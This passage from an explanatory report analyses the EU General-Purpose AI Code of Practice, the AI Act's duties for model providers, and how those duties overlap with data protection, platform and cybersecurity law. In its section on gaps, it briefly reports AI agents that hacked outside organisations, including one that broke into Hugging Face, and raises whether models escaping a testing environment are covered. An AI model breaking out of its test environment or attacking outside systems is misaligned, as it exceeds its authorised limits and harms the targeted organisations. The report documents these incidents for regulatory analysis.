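# The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the problem of duplicated compliance

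## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the meaning of duplicated compliance

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows developers of large AI models how they can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, organised the drafting, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

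The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but developers of general-purpose models must follow other EU laws too. A company that trains a model on text from the web and sells access to it in Europe is also subject to rules on personal data and copyright. If it runs an online platform, platform law applies as well, and its customers may be banks or medical device makers with their own rules to follow. The company may end up doing the same compliance work twice, depending on what each law requires.

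### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A system is the software people use, which infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on the GPT models.

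The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting and credit scoring, down to the many systems with little or no risk. This scheme is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses, and Chapter V of the Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models.

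The European Commission's *General FAQ* on those rules gives a rule of thumb for recognising a general-purpose model. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, so the test covers many models. However, a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

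The duties in Chapter V apply to the provider, which is the firm that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the firm is based, and whether customers download the model, access it through a programming interface or use it inside a finished app.

A downstream firm, which builds another company's model into its own product or uses it in its business, is not the provider of that model, but it may well be the provider of a system. For example, a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on a purchased model will have to meet the high-risk rules for that tool, while the model's developer keeps the Chapter V duties. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Fine-tuning the model rarely changes this division of duties. According to the European Commission, the downstream firm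 becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and even then it need only document its own changes.

One company can hold both roles. OpenAI makes the models and offers ChatGPT, so it has to follow the rules for both models and systems.

### What a model provider has to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must:

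- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream firms enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting rightholders' reservations against the mining of their works;
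- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They still need the copyright policy and the summary.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may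 argue that its model is less capable than its training compute implies, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from these duties.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these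 risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation of people, damage to their fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

These provisions are very short. The cybersecurity duty is a single sentence that does not specify how well a server room must be protected.

### What the Code does, and who has signed it

Codes of practice fill in the detail of the Act's rules. Under Article 56 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*), the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting and may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, with support from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55, and may give it general validity throughout the EU. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have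 set common rules itself.

The Code has three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure. The Transparency chapter turns the documentation duties into a form, which signatories fill in before release and keep for ten years. They also answer a downstream firm's request for information within 14 days. The Copyright chapter covers how signatories collect material from the web, limit infringing output and handle complaints. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is by far the most demanding. Signatories write a framework for managing those risks, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on the model. They also report some incidents on tight deadlines, such as two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

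In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

Providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

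Signing the code also does not count toward compliance with laws other than the AI Act. A firm that fully follows the Copyright chapter may still infringe copyright, and a data protection authority can still question the firm separately. The European Commission stresses that its guidelines on the model rules "apply solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws".

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does. It can choose its own methods, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate, without relying on the Code.

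In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, the European companies Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs, and much smaller developers such as Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Article 56 provides for the opposite kind of partial adherence, in which providers whose models pose no systemic risk leave out that chapter because they don't need it. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

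### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that time, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

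The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, whereas national authorities deal with most AI systems (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The office is small for this job. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Downstream firms can help by using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report model providers they suspect of breaking Articles 53 to 55.

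The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes a clear change from the cooperative tone of the previous year. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked the leading laboratories how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These developers had not published the training-data summary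 or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer receives a second request, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The Commission was still collecting information in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

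### Overlap, duplication, conflict and gap

Overlap and duplication need different remedies, but people who complain about the burden of EU digital law often treat them as the same thing.

Two laws overlap when they apply to the same firm and the same conduct or risk, as in the case of the chatbot Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes both that case and a new ban in the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has covered AI systems that generate such images of people without their consent. A company that runs both a chatbot and a platform must therefore obey two laws on the same harm, but the work they require is different. The Digital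 Services Act concerns what the company does about risks on its service, while the ban concerns what the chatbot can produce, so repealing either would remove some protection.

Duplication is narrower and means that a firm must do substantially the same work twice, or submit it twice, without making anyone safer. For example, a developer that had recorded the origin of its training data for the AI Office would be duplicating work if it had to retype the same facts into another regulator's form when that regulator could have read the first one.

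Two duties on the same subject do not necessarily duplicate compliance work. Article 53, for example, requires documentation for the authorities and for downstream firms, which the Commission describes as two separate sets. The Code's Model Documentation Form covers both, so a signatory can keep one record and give each reader the relevant parts. The same can work across two laws if one regulator accepts a document written for another. The number of laws that apply to a firm is therefore a poor measure of its burden. Even a harmless overlap adds some work, however, because somebody has to read both laws and establish that one document satisfies them.

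Two duties conflict when meeting one makes it harder, or impossible, to meet the other. The Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to monitoring their models after release, which they can do partly by logging how people use them. Data protection law requires firms to hold no more personal data than they need. Longer logs help a firm monitor its models but make it harder to limit the personal data it holds. This conflict is mild, because the Code refers to logging that preserves privacy, and a careful firm can probably meet both duties.

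A gap is a risk or an actor that none of the laws covers. The incidents that the Commission has been asking about may involve one. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

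The wording of the Act supports both answers. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, which suggests that a model still in testing is outside Chapter V. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also makes clear that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, although it is debatable whether a test amounts to use.

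The broader reading seems better, because a duty to assess the risks of development would achieve little if it began only at release. A developer could reply that the duty covers a model's development retrospectively, once the model is on sale, and never applies to a model that stays in the laboratory. Only the Court of Justice can settle this authoritatively. Even if it sided with the developer, there would be a gap only if the other laws, especially cybersecurity law, did not apply to the developer either.

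## How the Code's drafters dealt with existing EU law

The experts who drafted the Code could not change the EU's laws on platforms, personal data or cybersecurity. They could only decide how the Code would refer to those laws and whether firms could reuse work they had already done for another regulator. The final Code refers to other laws briefly and allows almost no such reuse, although it considerably reduces repeated work within the AI Act itself.

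The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission, the process drew more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Participants had to comment on the first draft by 28 November 2024, and the second appeared three weeks later, on 19 December. A third followed in March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July, two months after the Act's deadline.

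### References to other laws in the drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described the Act and the Code as "without prejudice to the rules laid down by Union and national law", a legal formula meaning that other rules keep their full force. This clause appeared in the part on documentation and copyright, but the part on systemic risk had no equivalent. The draft cited the EU's copyright and whistleblower directives but did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation, and it used the Digital Services Act only for its definition of a search engine.

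An appendix on acceptable use policies, in which developers set out what customers may do with a model, came closer to helping firms with several laws at once. Signatories were to give downstream firms all the information about the model that they needed to comply with "existing regulations" for their product. A bank could have used that sentence to request information that its financial supervisor wanted. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* omits the sentence from the same appendix but keeps the general clause word for word.

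Under the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which covered the whole Code, signatories would interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance "and with applicable Union laws". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the final text of that chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept the reference to guidance but replaced the reference to other laws with a recital that the chapter "forms part of, and is complemented by, other Union laws".

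These wording changes probably make little legal difference. A voluntary code ranks below every EU regulation and directive, so it could not override them even if it had no clause on the subject.

A change in the Code's objectives may matter more. In all three drafts, the documentation was meant partly to help downstream firms meet their duties under the AI Act "or other regulations". The final objectives cover only compliance with the AI Act. A developer can still write documentation that helps a medical device maker with its other duties, but the device maker has less basis in the Code for requesting it.

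### What the drafters cut or softened

The second draft contained key performance indicators, specific pieces of evidence that a signatory had kept a commitment, such as proof that it had set up a contact point for rightsholders. The experts dropped the indicators in March 2025. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, described the reorganised draft as an attempt to remove redundancies. But the experts said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" in place of the indicators, and in the copyright section they wrote parts of some indicators into the measures. Firms therefore no longer had to prepare separate evidence for each indicator, but they still had to do some of the work the indicators had required.

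The number of commitments on systemic risk also fell, from 19 in December to 16 in March and 10 in the final text, partly because the drafters rearranged them. For instance, the commitment to notify the AI Office became a set of measures under other headings.

The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to four. The first draft listed:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
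- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

In December the experts folded automated AI research into loss of control and excluded deliberate misuse of models from the last item on the list. The final text no longer lists discrimination. Signatories must still consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, among many others, but they decide for themselves whether such a risk is systemic.

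The EU already has laws on discrimination and privacy, so the shorter list reduces overlap, though this seems to be a side effect. In the second draft, the experts explained how they had chosen the risks. They considered, for example, whether a risk was specific to the most capable models, how quickly the harm could spread and whether model developers could assess it. Neither these criteria nor those in the final text include whether another law already deals with the risk, so nobody applying them had to check whether equality law applies to the developer of a model as well as the employer or bank that uses it. If it doesn't, shortening the list has left a gap.

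Whistleblowing shows more directly what can happen when a code leaves a subject to another law. In the first draft, signatories committed to setting up reporting channels and protecting the people who used them. By March the commitment had narrowed to not retaliating against workers who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final chapter has no separate commitment on whistleblowing. It lists non-retaliation as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", and its recital on existing laws preserves firms' duties under the whistleblower directive. That directive is the only EU legislative act the chapter names apart from the AI Act.

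The experts doubted that the directive was enough. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in a web edition published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, includes a statement in which the experts gave whistleblower protection as an example of a remaining legal gap. They recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel, with rights equal to those that national channels offer. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on their drafting without specifying them, so it is unclear whether they gave up the commitment willingly.

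The third draft required signatories to reach at least the third level, or an equivalent, on a security scale developed by the American research institute RAND. The final chapter lets signatories set their own security goal instead, but that goal must cover outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. The requirements therefore changed less than the removal of the RAND minimum suggests. In November 2024 the experts asked participants how security standards for these models should differ from existing standards in other fields. The final chapter does not refer to any of the EU's cybersecurity laws.

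### What participants asked for

The consultation gave participants little reason to write about overlap with existing EU law. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, answered the Commission's questionnaire that opened the process in 2024. The questionnaire had sections on general-purpose models, systemic risk and the review of the Code, and copyright was the only field of EU law besides the AI Act with its own heading. The later surveys were more open. The survey on the first draft, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), let participants comment on the content as they wished and received 354 submissions. The survey on the second draft received 336.

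In the best-known objection from a developer, Meta refused to sign because, in its view, the Code's measures went far beyond the AI Act. The experts had expected arguments about burden. In the first draft, they asked how burdensome it would be to publish safety reports, given that developers already publish model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests). They also asked what a standard template could look like "to reduce compliance costs, especially for smaller providers", and promised to combine that documentation with the rest of what the Act requires. These questions were about duplicated work within the Act, or between the Code and what companies already did voluntarily.

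Civil society groups wanted the Code to remain demanding. Responding to the third draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the Code should reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. She compared models to car engines. Authorities set safety standards for the engine and do not separately certify every type of car built with it.

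Her comparison supports strict rules for model developers, but it is also an argument against duplication. If a developer tests a model thoroughly, the thousands of firms that build on it should not have to repeat the tests. Firms can rely on the developer's tests only where those tests cover the risks that matter to them. A bank that wants to know whether its credit-scoring tool discriminates learns little from a test of whether the underlying model can help to make a biological weapon. Because discrimination is not on the list of mandatory risks, the bank may have to do most of the testing for it itself.

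### What the final clauses on existing law do

In EU legislation, recitals explain the binding articles and help courts interpret them, but they do not create rights or duties on their own. The recitals of a voluntary code can hardly do more. The recital on existing laws therefore does not entitle a firm to submit a document it wrote for another regulator, and none of the chapter's measures does either.

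The Code comes closest to addressing duplicated compliance in a clause of Commitment 7, which covers the Model Report. In this report, a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. If the signatory has already given the AI Office relevant information in another report, it may refer to that report instead of repeating the information. The clause does not extend to information held by other authorities, or even by other parts of the Commission. Google, for example, sends the Commission risk assessments of its largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, but the clause does not entitle it to cite those assessments in a Model Report.

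The recital on proportionality allows signatories not to "duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the systemic risks stemming from the model". A firm might argue that this includes assessments made under another law, but the natural reading is that it covers only the firm's earlier work under the Code. The measure that puts the recital into practice refers only to the model's "previous systemic risk assessments", and the glossary defines systemic risk assessment as the steps in the Code's own Commitments 2 to 4.

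The chapter contains several other savings of this internal kind:

- A signatory may write one Model Report for several models if it cannot explain its work on one without the others.
- It may add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they happen within the same reporting period.
- A model that is no riskier than one the firm has already assessed needs no outside evaluation and no published summary.

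Other clauses prevent conflicts between laws that would force a firm to break one to comply with another. Signatories may redact an incident report where other EU law requires it, and other rules on the same information take precedence over the five-year retention period for incident records. But a firm that redacts a report still has to write it, and may have to write another for a different authority.

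Two passages could save some work. Under the recital on existing laws, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover the same ground as the chapter. A firm that follows an international security standard to satisfy several regulators could then show them all the same evidence. Signatories also need not keep a single file of records on how they managed their risks and why they chose their methods. They may compile these records when the AI Office asks, so a firm could draw on files it keeps under another law. In both cases, the AI Office decides whether the material is good enough.

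The experts could have been more definite, since they included a presumption on another subject in the same chapter. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk, and the chapter presumes that a firm has done so if it follows a listed structure, such as a board committee for oversight and a separate executive for monitoring. A similar clause could have named documents under other laws that the AI Office would accept unless it found a reason not to. The clause would have bound only the AI Office, so a data protection authority, for instance, could still have refused to accept a Model Report. A document written for one purpose may also leave out what another regulator needs. Even so, the clause would have saved firms from arguing each case separately.

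Smaller firms get more specific help, although none of it concerns other laws. The recital on firm size calls for simplified compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. It gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example, but none of the measures exempts any firm from a report. Smaller firms may put less detail in the Model Report, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluators.

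Few firms have used this help so far, because training a model above the Act's threshold is very expensive. The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter, but their statement warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. If the Commission keeps the current threshold, more small firms will have to rely on these clauses, and they will still have the same data protection and cybersecurity duties.

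### Whether the Code goes beyond the AI Act

The European Commission maintains that the Code helps providers meet their existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Commission is right that the Code imposes no obligations in the strict legal sense, because nobody has to sign it and signatories may withdraw at any time.

In practice, the Code also affects firms that don't sign it, because they must justify their own methods to the Commission. The *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. These firms may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It therefore matters whether the Code's measures stay close to the text of the Act, and the measures on outside evaluators and on publication are good tests of this.

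#### Outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. They are exempt from using independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

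Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not require external evaluators. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which suggests that either may be enough, but the Code makes external testing the norm.

The Code's measure on outside testing adds work that a provider could plausibly avoid if it had only the Act to follow. The Act applies the words "state of the art" to protocols and tools, and it is a stretch to read them as a rule about who does the testing. The best defence of the measure is that good practice now includes outside testing, because developers have an interest in finding their own models safe. On that view, the Code only describes what "state of the art" means. The measure is sensible, and the Act permits it as one way of complying.

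The experts had already softened the requirement for outside assessment considerably. The third draft committed signatories to obtaining outside assessments of systemic risk as a whole, including model evaluations. The final appendix covers only the evaluations. Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, again with an exception for models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

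#### Publication

Measure 10.2 concerns public summaries of a signatory's safety framework and Model Reports. The chapter cites Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) as its basis, but these articles require documentation and reports only for the authorities, not for the public.

In the first draft, signatories would have published both documents, with redactions for security and trade secrets. The final measure requires them to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", so it adds very little to the Act. Article 55 already requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If they cannot do that without publishing a summary, the Act arguably requires publication anyway. If they can, the Code does not require it either. Signatories and the AI Office may still disagree about when publication is necessary.

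The Commission's claim therefore holds for publication but is doubtful for outside evaluators, at least with respect to burdens. It also covers only how the Code compares with the AI Act, so it leaves open whether firms with several regulators must do the same work twice. For example, the Code's security measures fall well within Article 55, but a firm may still have to document many of the same safeguards under cybersecurity law.

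### What a review could change

The final Safety and Security chapter has no review clause, so its review rests on Article 56(8) of the Act, under which the AI Office encourages and facilitates the adaptation of codes where appropriate. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027. It may propose updates because of new technology, changes in the risks or experience with applying the Act, and duplicated paperwork would count as such experience.

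Simple changes to the Code could solve some of the problems above. The clause in Commitment 7 could cover reports to any EU or national authority, if the firm encloses the relevant pages. A table could show which parts of a Model Report a firm may take from documents under other laws. The review could also restore the sentence on information for downstream firms, or return discrimination to the list of mandatory risks if no other law turns out to cover the developer's part.

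Any new text requires the signatories' agreement. The Commission will share updates with them and invite them to sign again. A firm is likely to accept a revision that saves it work, but has less reason to accept one that adds duties. The experts had recommended that emergency updates take effect immediately in rare cases, but the procedure the Commission describes does not provide for this.

Guidance may be quicker for small changes. The AI Office can clarify the Code's concepts without a new round of signatures, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. The Office could explain, for instance, when it considers a security certificate or another regulator's form sufficient evidence. Guidance could not, however, add commitments missing from the text.

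The Act does not require the AI Office to check for duplication when it reviews the Code. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* quotes the monitoring provision, under which the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 and achieves its objectives. A code can pass that test even if firms must also submit half of its content to another authority. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025, subject to further monitoring and possible adaptation.

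A review also cannot change the other laws or oblige the authorities that enforce them to accept documents written for the Code. It could make the AI Office more willing to read what firms have written for other authorities, but whether those authorities accept the Code's documents in return would depend on them or on the EU legislature.

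## How to map overlaps and gaps between the AI Act and other EU laws

Before the AI Office can sensibly accept a document written for another regulator, it needs to know which duties in the AI Act and the other law require the same work. Comparing whole laws is too coarse for this. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) counts 171 EU digital laws, up from about 20 in 2010, and 315 EU-level bodies with 597 mandates to govern, implement or enforce them. With so many laws and bodies, it is hard to find out which rules apply, although many of the mandates have nothing to do with enforcement. The Commission holds a third of the 597 mandates, and only 18 of those concern enforcement.

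A useful map compares single duties. It shows where a firm would repeat work, and where nobody has to do anything about a risk.

### The method in five steps

1. Split each law into single duties, each of which requires one kind of firm to do one thing. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, contains at least four, from evaluating the model to securing it.
2. Record seven facts about each duty: who owes it, what triggers it, which conduct or risk it covers, what the firm must produce, who receives the result, when it is due, and the maximum penalty.
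3. Choose a type of firm, drop the duties it does not owe, and compare the rest in pairs.
4. Classify each pair as duplication, partial overlap, conflict or no overlap.
5. List the risks that the firm's products create and cross out every risk that some duty covers. Whatever remains is a gap.

Choosing the firm first keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Since *n* duties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, fifty duties require 1,225 comparisons. The 171 laws would form 14,535 pairs even before anyone split them into duties.

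The mapper can classify a pair of duties by asking whether one document would satisfy both. If it would, and delivering it twice adds no protection, the duties are duplicates. The second condition requires judgement, because two authorities that read the same facts may notice different problems. If only part of the document would serve both duties, they overlap partially. The map should name that part, because "partial overlap" could otherwise mean anything from one shared paragraph to nearly the whole report.

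The seven facts also help identify a remedy. If two duties differ only in who receives the document, the authorities could share one copy. If they differ only in timing, common deadlines may be enough. But if they cover different risks, the legislator probably wanted both. Zenner and Koomen cite TikTok's recommender system, which falls under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's audiovisual media directive, each with its own oversight and timetable. TikTok's burden depends on whether these laws require four different analyses or the same analysis on four dates.

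For the last step, the list of risks has to come from outside the laws, for example from incident records or safety research. Someone who took the list from the laws themselves would find no gaps, because every risk on it would already have a corresponding duty.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with systemic risk and signed the Code. It offers the public a chatbot with web search and sells access to the model to a bank, which builds a credit-scoring tool on it. The chatbot's search function has more than 45 million users in the EU, and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT has received this designation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

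The table covers five of the many duties these two firms would have.

| | Assessing the model's risks (AI Act) | Assessing the search engine's risks (Digital Services Act) | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Informing downstream firms (AI Act) | Documenting the credit-scoring tool (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Bank |
| Trigger | Model with systemic risk | Over 45 million EU users, and designation | Data use likely to put people's rights at high risk | Release of a general-purpose model | High-risk AI system |
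| What it covers | Large-scale harm from the model | Systemic harm from the service's design and use | Harm to people whose data the firm uses | What the model can and cannot do | Design, testing and risks of the tool |
| What the firm produces | Model Report | Risk assessment report | Written assessment | Information about the model | Technical documentation |
| Who receives it | AI Office | Commission and national coordinator, later the public | Data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Bank | National authority, on request |
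| When | By release, as a rule | Yearly, and before critical new features | Before the data use begins | Within 14 days of a request | Before use, from December 2027 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 6% of turnover | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

None of the ten possible pairs is a complete duplication. The assessments of the model and of the search engine come closest, since both deal with threats to fundamental rights, but they examine different things. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose paper Uuk summarises, concludes that a provider's AI Act documentation can inform a platform's risk assessment but cannot replace it. The developer could reuse its description of the model and some test results, but would still have to analyse how people use the search engine. It would duplicate work if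 it had to write out the shared material again for a different reader.

The data protection assessment overlaps with both of these only where they deal with privacy.

The developer's duty to give the bank information does not overlap with the bank's duty to produce its own documentation, because the duties fall on different firms. But the better the developer's information, the less the bank has to find out for itself. A map should therefore also record where material produced under one duty helps a firm meet another, since these links can save a downstream firm the most work.

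None of the five duties conflicts with another. The table would show a conflict if it also included the Code's monitoring of released models and the GDPR's limits on keeping personal data.

The example has a possible gap, which comes from the Code's shorter list of mandatory risks. If a bias in the model makes the bank's tool score some groups unfairly, the developer may decide that this is not a systemic risk. The Digital Services Act doesn't close the gap because, as Böswald notes, it does not regulate how developers build or train models. Unless equality law applies to the developer, nobody is responsible for correcting the bias in the model itself.

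### Two earlier maps

*The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, compared the draft AI Act with 14 pieces of legislation. The researchers studied the Commission's proposal and the changes the Council and Parliament were discussing, interviewed experts from industry, civil society and academia, and held an online workshop. They identified 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies in seven fields, including data protection, cybersecurity and liability.

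Some of Bogucki and colleagues' most useful findings concern gaps that arose because legislators were trying to avoid overlap. The Commission had left search engines, content moderation and recommender systems off its list of high-risk uses because platform law was going to cover them. Bogucki and colleagues warned that this would leave a gap if platform law lacked comparable safeguards. They found a similar problem in healthcare. The drafters seemed to assume that the law on medical devices covered all medical uses of AI, but that law excludes software for tracking medication and many administrative systems in hospitals.

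They also criticised the draft for assuming one system, one risk and one user. Several low-risk systems can interact to cause serious harm. Comparing duties in pairs would never reveal this. The researchers thought a planned AI liability law might cover such cases. Four years later, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had neglected AI liability, according to Uuk.

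The CEPS study was published shortly before ChatGPT was released, when legislators had not yet written Chapter V, so it cannot show how the duties of model providers relate to other laws.

Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) worked from the final text of the AI Act in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study requested by Parliament's industry committee. They used legal analysis and a literature review. In nine tables, they compared the Act with the GDPR, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, three cybersecurity laws and the EU's general framework for product law. They labelled each interaction as an overlap, a gap or an inconsistency, and suggested remedies for some.

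These labels do not distinguish duplication from other kinds of overlap. For example, some firms and public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and often need a data protection impact assessment as well. Graux and colleagues call this duplication, although they point out that the two assessments differ in scope, supervision and procedure. Under a stricter definition, it is a partial overlap, and some of the extra work adds protection.

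The researchers also identified repetition across firms, which a map for a single firm would not show. Many companies may use the same AI system for the same purpose, and each must do its own compliance work. They suggest borrowing the "block exemption" from competition law, so that firms that use a system in a standard way and take prescribed precautions would be exempt from some duties.

Both maps leave out important areas. On intellectual property, the CEPS study covered trade secrets, while the Parliament study did not cover copyright law. Neither systematically covered banking law, which the European Banking Authority has since compared with the AI Act.

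Neither study was designed to measure the burden the overlaps create. One of the 35 entries in the CEPS study might be a mismatched definition that takes a lawyer an afternoon to deal with, and another an assessment that a firm must repeat every year. Graux and colleagues acknowledged that the AI Act was too recent for "definitive evidence on impacts", but they nevertheless claimed in their summary that overlapping requirements often "deter uptake" and "delay time to market". This may well be true, but a comparison of legal texts cannot establish it. That would require data from firms on how many hours they spend on these duties and how many they would save if one were removed.

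### Legal tools for resolving an overlap

Once a map has identified an overlap, there are six main ways to deal with it.

| Tool | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Explains how to meet both duties with the least work | A decision by the AI Office on the AI Act, and the other authority's agreement for joint guidance |
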